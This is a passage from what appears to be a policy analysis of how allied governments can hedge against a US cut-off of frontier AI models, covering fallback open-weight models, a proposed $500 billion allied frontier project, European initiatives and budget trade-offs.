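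Holding the allies together would be hard, since Washington could offer any of them a good private deal. Washington can cut off a model within hours, while a halt to deliveries of chip-making machines would take months to reduce anyone's supply of chips. A halt would also hurt Dutch, Japanese and Korean exporters. The allies' leverage is therefore more useful for negotiating an access agreement in advance than for reversing a sudden order.

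A friendlier approach is for an ally to offer fast construction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data-centre finances and found that the time needed to get a centre running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. An ally that can grant permits and grid connections quickly could ask a developer, in return, to sell in the ally's market any model on general sale in America. Leicht prefers such deals with companies to treaties with Washington, because a developer with billions invested abroad has its own reason to lobby against a cut-off.

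Chatham House has described another option, in which a government commits fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. This saves the expense of alternatives, but it works only if the guarantee holds when the superpower's government changes or acts in anger. That is hard to assume after the June order, which excluded close allies as well as rivals.

Which second supplier a company needs depends on how many American models a dispute affects. OpenAI's models stayed available in June, so a second American supplier would have been enough. It would not help if Washington restricted every American model in the company's country. A business that could not survive that should keep a fallback outside American control.

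### Withdrawal: fall back on models nobody can recall

If Washington withdraws its strongest models from export, it can limit the damage by leaving older ones on sale, setting a review date, and giving allies the results of defensive work. American engineers could use a restricted model to find flaws in widely used software and share the fixes with allies, so that an allied hospital, for example, would get some of the protection without the model. Anthropic's code-scanning service does part of this for its customers.

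An allied government's quickest fallback is to run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no foreign company can see the requests or switch the service off. The strongest such models are mostly Chinese. One customer of the French developer Mistral replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026).

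Running a Chinese model in Frankfurt avoids sending data to China, but the developer may have trained unwanted behaviour into the weights, and testers can miss it. Future versions also depend on decisions in Beijing, where officials have drafted export controls that would cover the largest models. A government can keep using the version it has, but it shouldn't plan on receiving the next one. Sensible precautions include testing the model on the country's own languages and tasks, limiting what the servers can connect to, and keeping a non-Chinese open model ready for sensitive work, even if it is weaker.

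These steps replace routine services fairly well, but they don't replace a frontier model for defending a country against attackers who have one, which is why some people propose an allied model.

### The $500 billion allied model

Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June shutdown, estimates that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. His figures add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

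| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit a domestic backlash, such as electricity subsidies and money for host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American laboratories | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers in the member countries | $25 billion |
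| Renting and repurposing computing power until the new centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his computing numbers could be well off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. His $10 billion budget for 150 senior researchers doesn't match his own inputs, since at $5–8 million a year each they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower his total by little more than 1 per cent.

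In an interview on 19 June, he said he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a project starting in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion, and one starting in mid-2028 about $900 billion.

The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join later. Governments would provide most of the money and own the resulting company, but a small group of researchers would run it much like an American laboratory. Each country would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. Leicht thinks the project could produce a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after its data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after launch.

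The plan assumes that large amounts of computing power will remain the route to the frontier, that the project can hire people who know current methods before American laboratories become more secretive, that its members will stay when Washington offers them something better, and that Washington will let Nvidia sell the chips. To counter an American chip ban, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to restrict supplies of chip-making machines and materials. He hopes this would also turn Nvidia into an ally inside the United States, because Nvidia needs those supplies and likes having many customers. He calls it a highly risky bet that would use up most of the coalition's bargaining power.

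Money might also not be enough. Leicht points out that Meta and xAI have struggled despite their resources, and a new organisation answering to many governments would have extra handicaps. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. Leicht replies that those companies serve billions of users and the project would not have to. That is fair for the research phase, but once the project had a frontier model, it would need customers to pay for the next one.

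Leicht doubts that any of this will happen, since treasuries won't want to borrow such sums for a speculative project. But he argues that a cheaper attempt wouldn't make sense, because a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind, can't copy frontier models that Washington has hidden. If Washington hasn't hidden them, he thinks allies would do better to import them.

This dilemma leaves out two intermediate stances, tiered access and leverage. Under either, allies may be able to see and buy frontier models most of the time but still fear a sudden interruption. A model six months behind is useful during an interruption, and *Import Imperatives* recommends keeping one within reach for that purpose. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a similar case for sovereign models as an "always-on fallback", but still puts access to American frontier models first.

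Washington might object even to this smaller project. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an allied open-weight developer four months behind would give terrorists and hostile states every American discovery after that delay, and would undercut the American laboratories' sales. Chinese developers already do both at about the same lag, so an allied open-weight model would add less to the problem than he implies, and a closed allied fallback would add even less.

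### The case against dependence, and what governments have done

Some Europeans reject the idea that their governments should give almost anything for American models. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) opposes giving American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives in exchange for access, and argues that building frontier models into Europe's factories is dangerous. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, estimates in his November essay "Build or surrender" that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, according to Huxiu's summary. He argues that a model is a riskier dependency than the internet's open protocols because its owner can raise the price, limit its uses or withdraw it. If Europe gives up frontier research, its engineers also lose the chance to learn how to do it.

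Mensch sells the alternative, so he has an obvious interest. His point about skills is still good, because a country can't quickly rebuild a research team that left years ago. But it is a better argument for funding research than for making a hospital use a weaker model. Caffarra's worry about factories is a reason to negotiate over who keeps the production data, whichever country the model comes from.

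European governments have tried several approaches since June:

- In July the EU opened a €30 billion call for up to seven large computing centres, or "gigafactories". Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips will be American.
- In September, 19 EU countries backed a project to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*. The same month, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could benefit greatly from AI without developing the frontier technology itself.
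- On 30 November an EU envoy proposed simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).
- On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission, as announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). This non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).
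- A day later, eight large European companies promised joint AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

The new laboratory has initial funding of just over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Leicht's project would spend that much in less than a week. The laboratory could still find a better method or keep researchers in Europe, but governments shouldn't count it as insurance against losing American models. Europe's national efforts are also scattered. Piotr Sankowski, one of 59 founders and scientists who signed a letter warning Brussels that Europe is losing the race, blames national silos for holding Europe back in an interview with Kostanic (2026) for *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*.

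Europe would probably have built computing centres without the June order, though the order may have added urgency. Leicht was already complaining in June that the Commission had watered down its gigafactories and its frontier AI plans.

Japan and Germany have each announced plans for a sovereign foundation model. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls instead of having them imposed. Some governments are also moving closer to Washington. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that the common approach is to work with the American system where possible and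 build around it elsewhere.

### One budget, chosen before the stance is known

Suppose a mid-sized ally has $10 billion to spend on AI over four years and must commit most of it now. The amounts here are invented, and the table shows one reasonable way to divide the money.

| Spending | Amount | Open export | Tiered access | Leverage | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: training, clean records, redesigned services | $5bn | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off, with weaker models |
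| Routing software, regular tests and a spare model | $1bn | Lowers prices | Pays off | Pays off | Essential |
| Secure computing at home | $2bn | Little gain | Helps the ally qualify | Reduces pressure | Runs the fallback |
| Prepaid access to American frontier models | $1bn | Pays off | Pays off | Depends on the dispute | Mostly lost |
| Reserve | $1bn | More adoption | More vetting and security | More computing | More computing |

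The $1 billion for switching is insurance against a cut-off. Suppose services that rely on AI bring the ally $8 billion a year. An unprepared government that needs six months to replace a withdrawn model loses $4 billion, while a prepared one that needs two weeks loses about $0.3 billion. Preparation therefore saves $3.7 billion if a cut-off happens, and is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off over the four years is above 27 per cent. That chance was not negligible after June, and an order against a model that agencies had used for two years would be much more expensive than one against the three-day-old Fable 5.

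At Leicht's prices, the $2 billion for computing would buy and house about 20,000 chips. This is under 1 per cent of what his frontier project needs, but the chips could run existing open-weight models for a government's essential services.

The ally could instead bet on withdrawal by putting all $10 billion into the allied frontier model, for a 2 per cent share at Leicht's original price. If the ally sees a 30 per cent chance of a lasting withdrawal, and a 25 per cent chance that the project succeeds in that case, the combined chance is 7.5 per cent. Success would then have to be worth more than $133 billion to the ally to justify its contribution. A leader who believes that frontier AI will decide which countries stay independent could accept those odds, but not one who mainly wants better hospitals.

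Waiting would also cost money if the project's price rises as Leicht expects, because the same 2 per cent share would cost $14 billion a year later. Governments seriously considering the option can limit this cost by agreeing now on who would join, who would lead and where the data centres would go, without yet buying the chips.

Adoption and the ability to switch models are useful under all four stances. Prepaid American access is useful mainly under open export or tiered access. A coalition built around chip-making equipment is useful mainly if the US uses access as leverage. Nobody needs the coalition under open export, and under withdrawal Washington may care more about security than about any consequences the coalition could impose.

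### Washington's choice: a promise or a free hand

The US government now keeps its discretion over AI exports, even for packages in its own export programme. Officials can act within hours when a model turns out to be dangerous and can still use access as a bargaining tool, and they never have to reveal in advance what would make them intervene.

Much of the harm is to the export programme. A foreign health ministry comparing an American package with a Chinese or domestic one has to add the price of a spare model and the staff to test it. The seller must offer a discount, or the ministry may use the American model only for work it can do without. A shutdown also hurts developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Willison (2026) quoted during the June shutdown, pointed out that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch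 up. If that period is four months, an 18-day shutdown uses up 15 per cent of it. Ball added that companies are building their data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide.

A public promise of continued access would remove much of this problem, but a broad one would be reckless. Officials might have to leave a model running while a hostile intelligence service used it to attack power grids. Buyers would also doubt the promise, since a later president could break it. And Washington could no longer offer access in exchange for better security abroad.

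A narrower promise could cover models already on general sale and give ordinary foreign customers 90 days' notice before any restriction. Commerce could still suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but it would have to leave the previous version available and justify the suspension within two weeks. The promise would not cover vetted tools such as Mythos. If these terms had applied in June, Fable 5 could still have gone offline that evening, but foreign customers would have had a written assurance that Opus 4.8 would stay available.

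To make buyers believe it, Washington could write the terms into the designation of each export package and compensate customers for the cost of switching suppliers if it broke those terms. The Treasury would then have to pay whenever officials acted carelessly, but the prospect of paying would also make some officials hesitate in a real emergency. Exempting suspensions that an independent reviewer upholds would reduce that hesitation. Washington would also give up the threat of switching off a friendly country's ordinary office software, but that threat is of little use in bargaining if carrying it out once drives the customer to another supplier.
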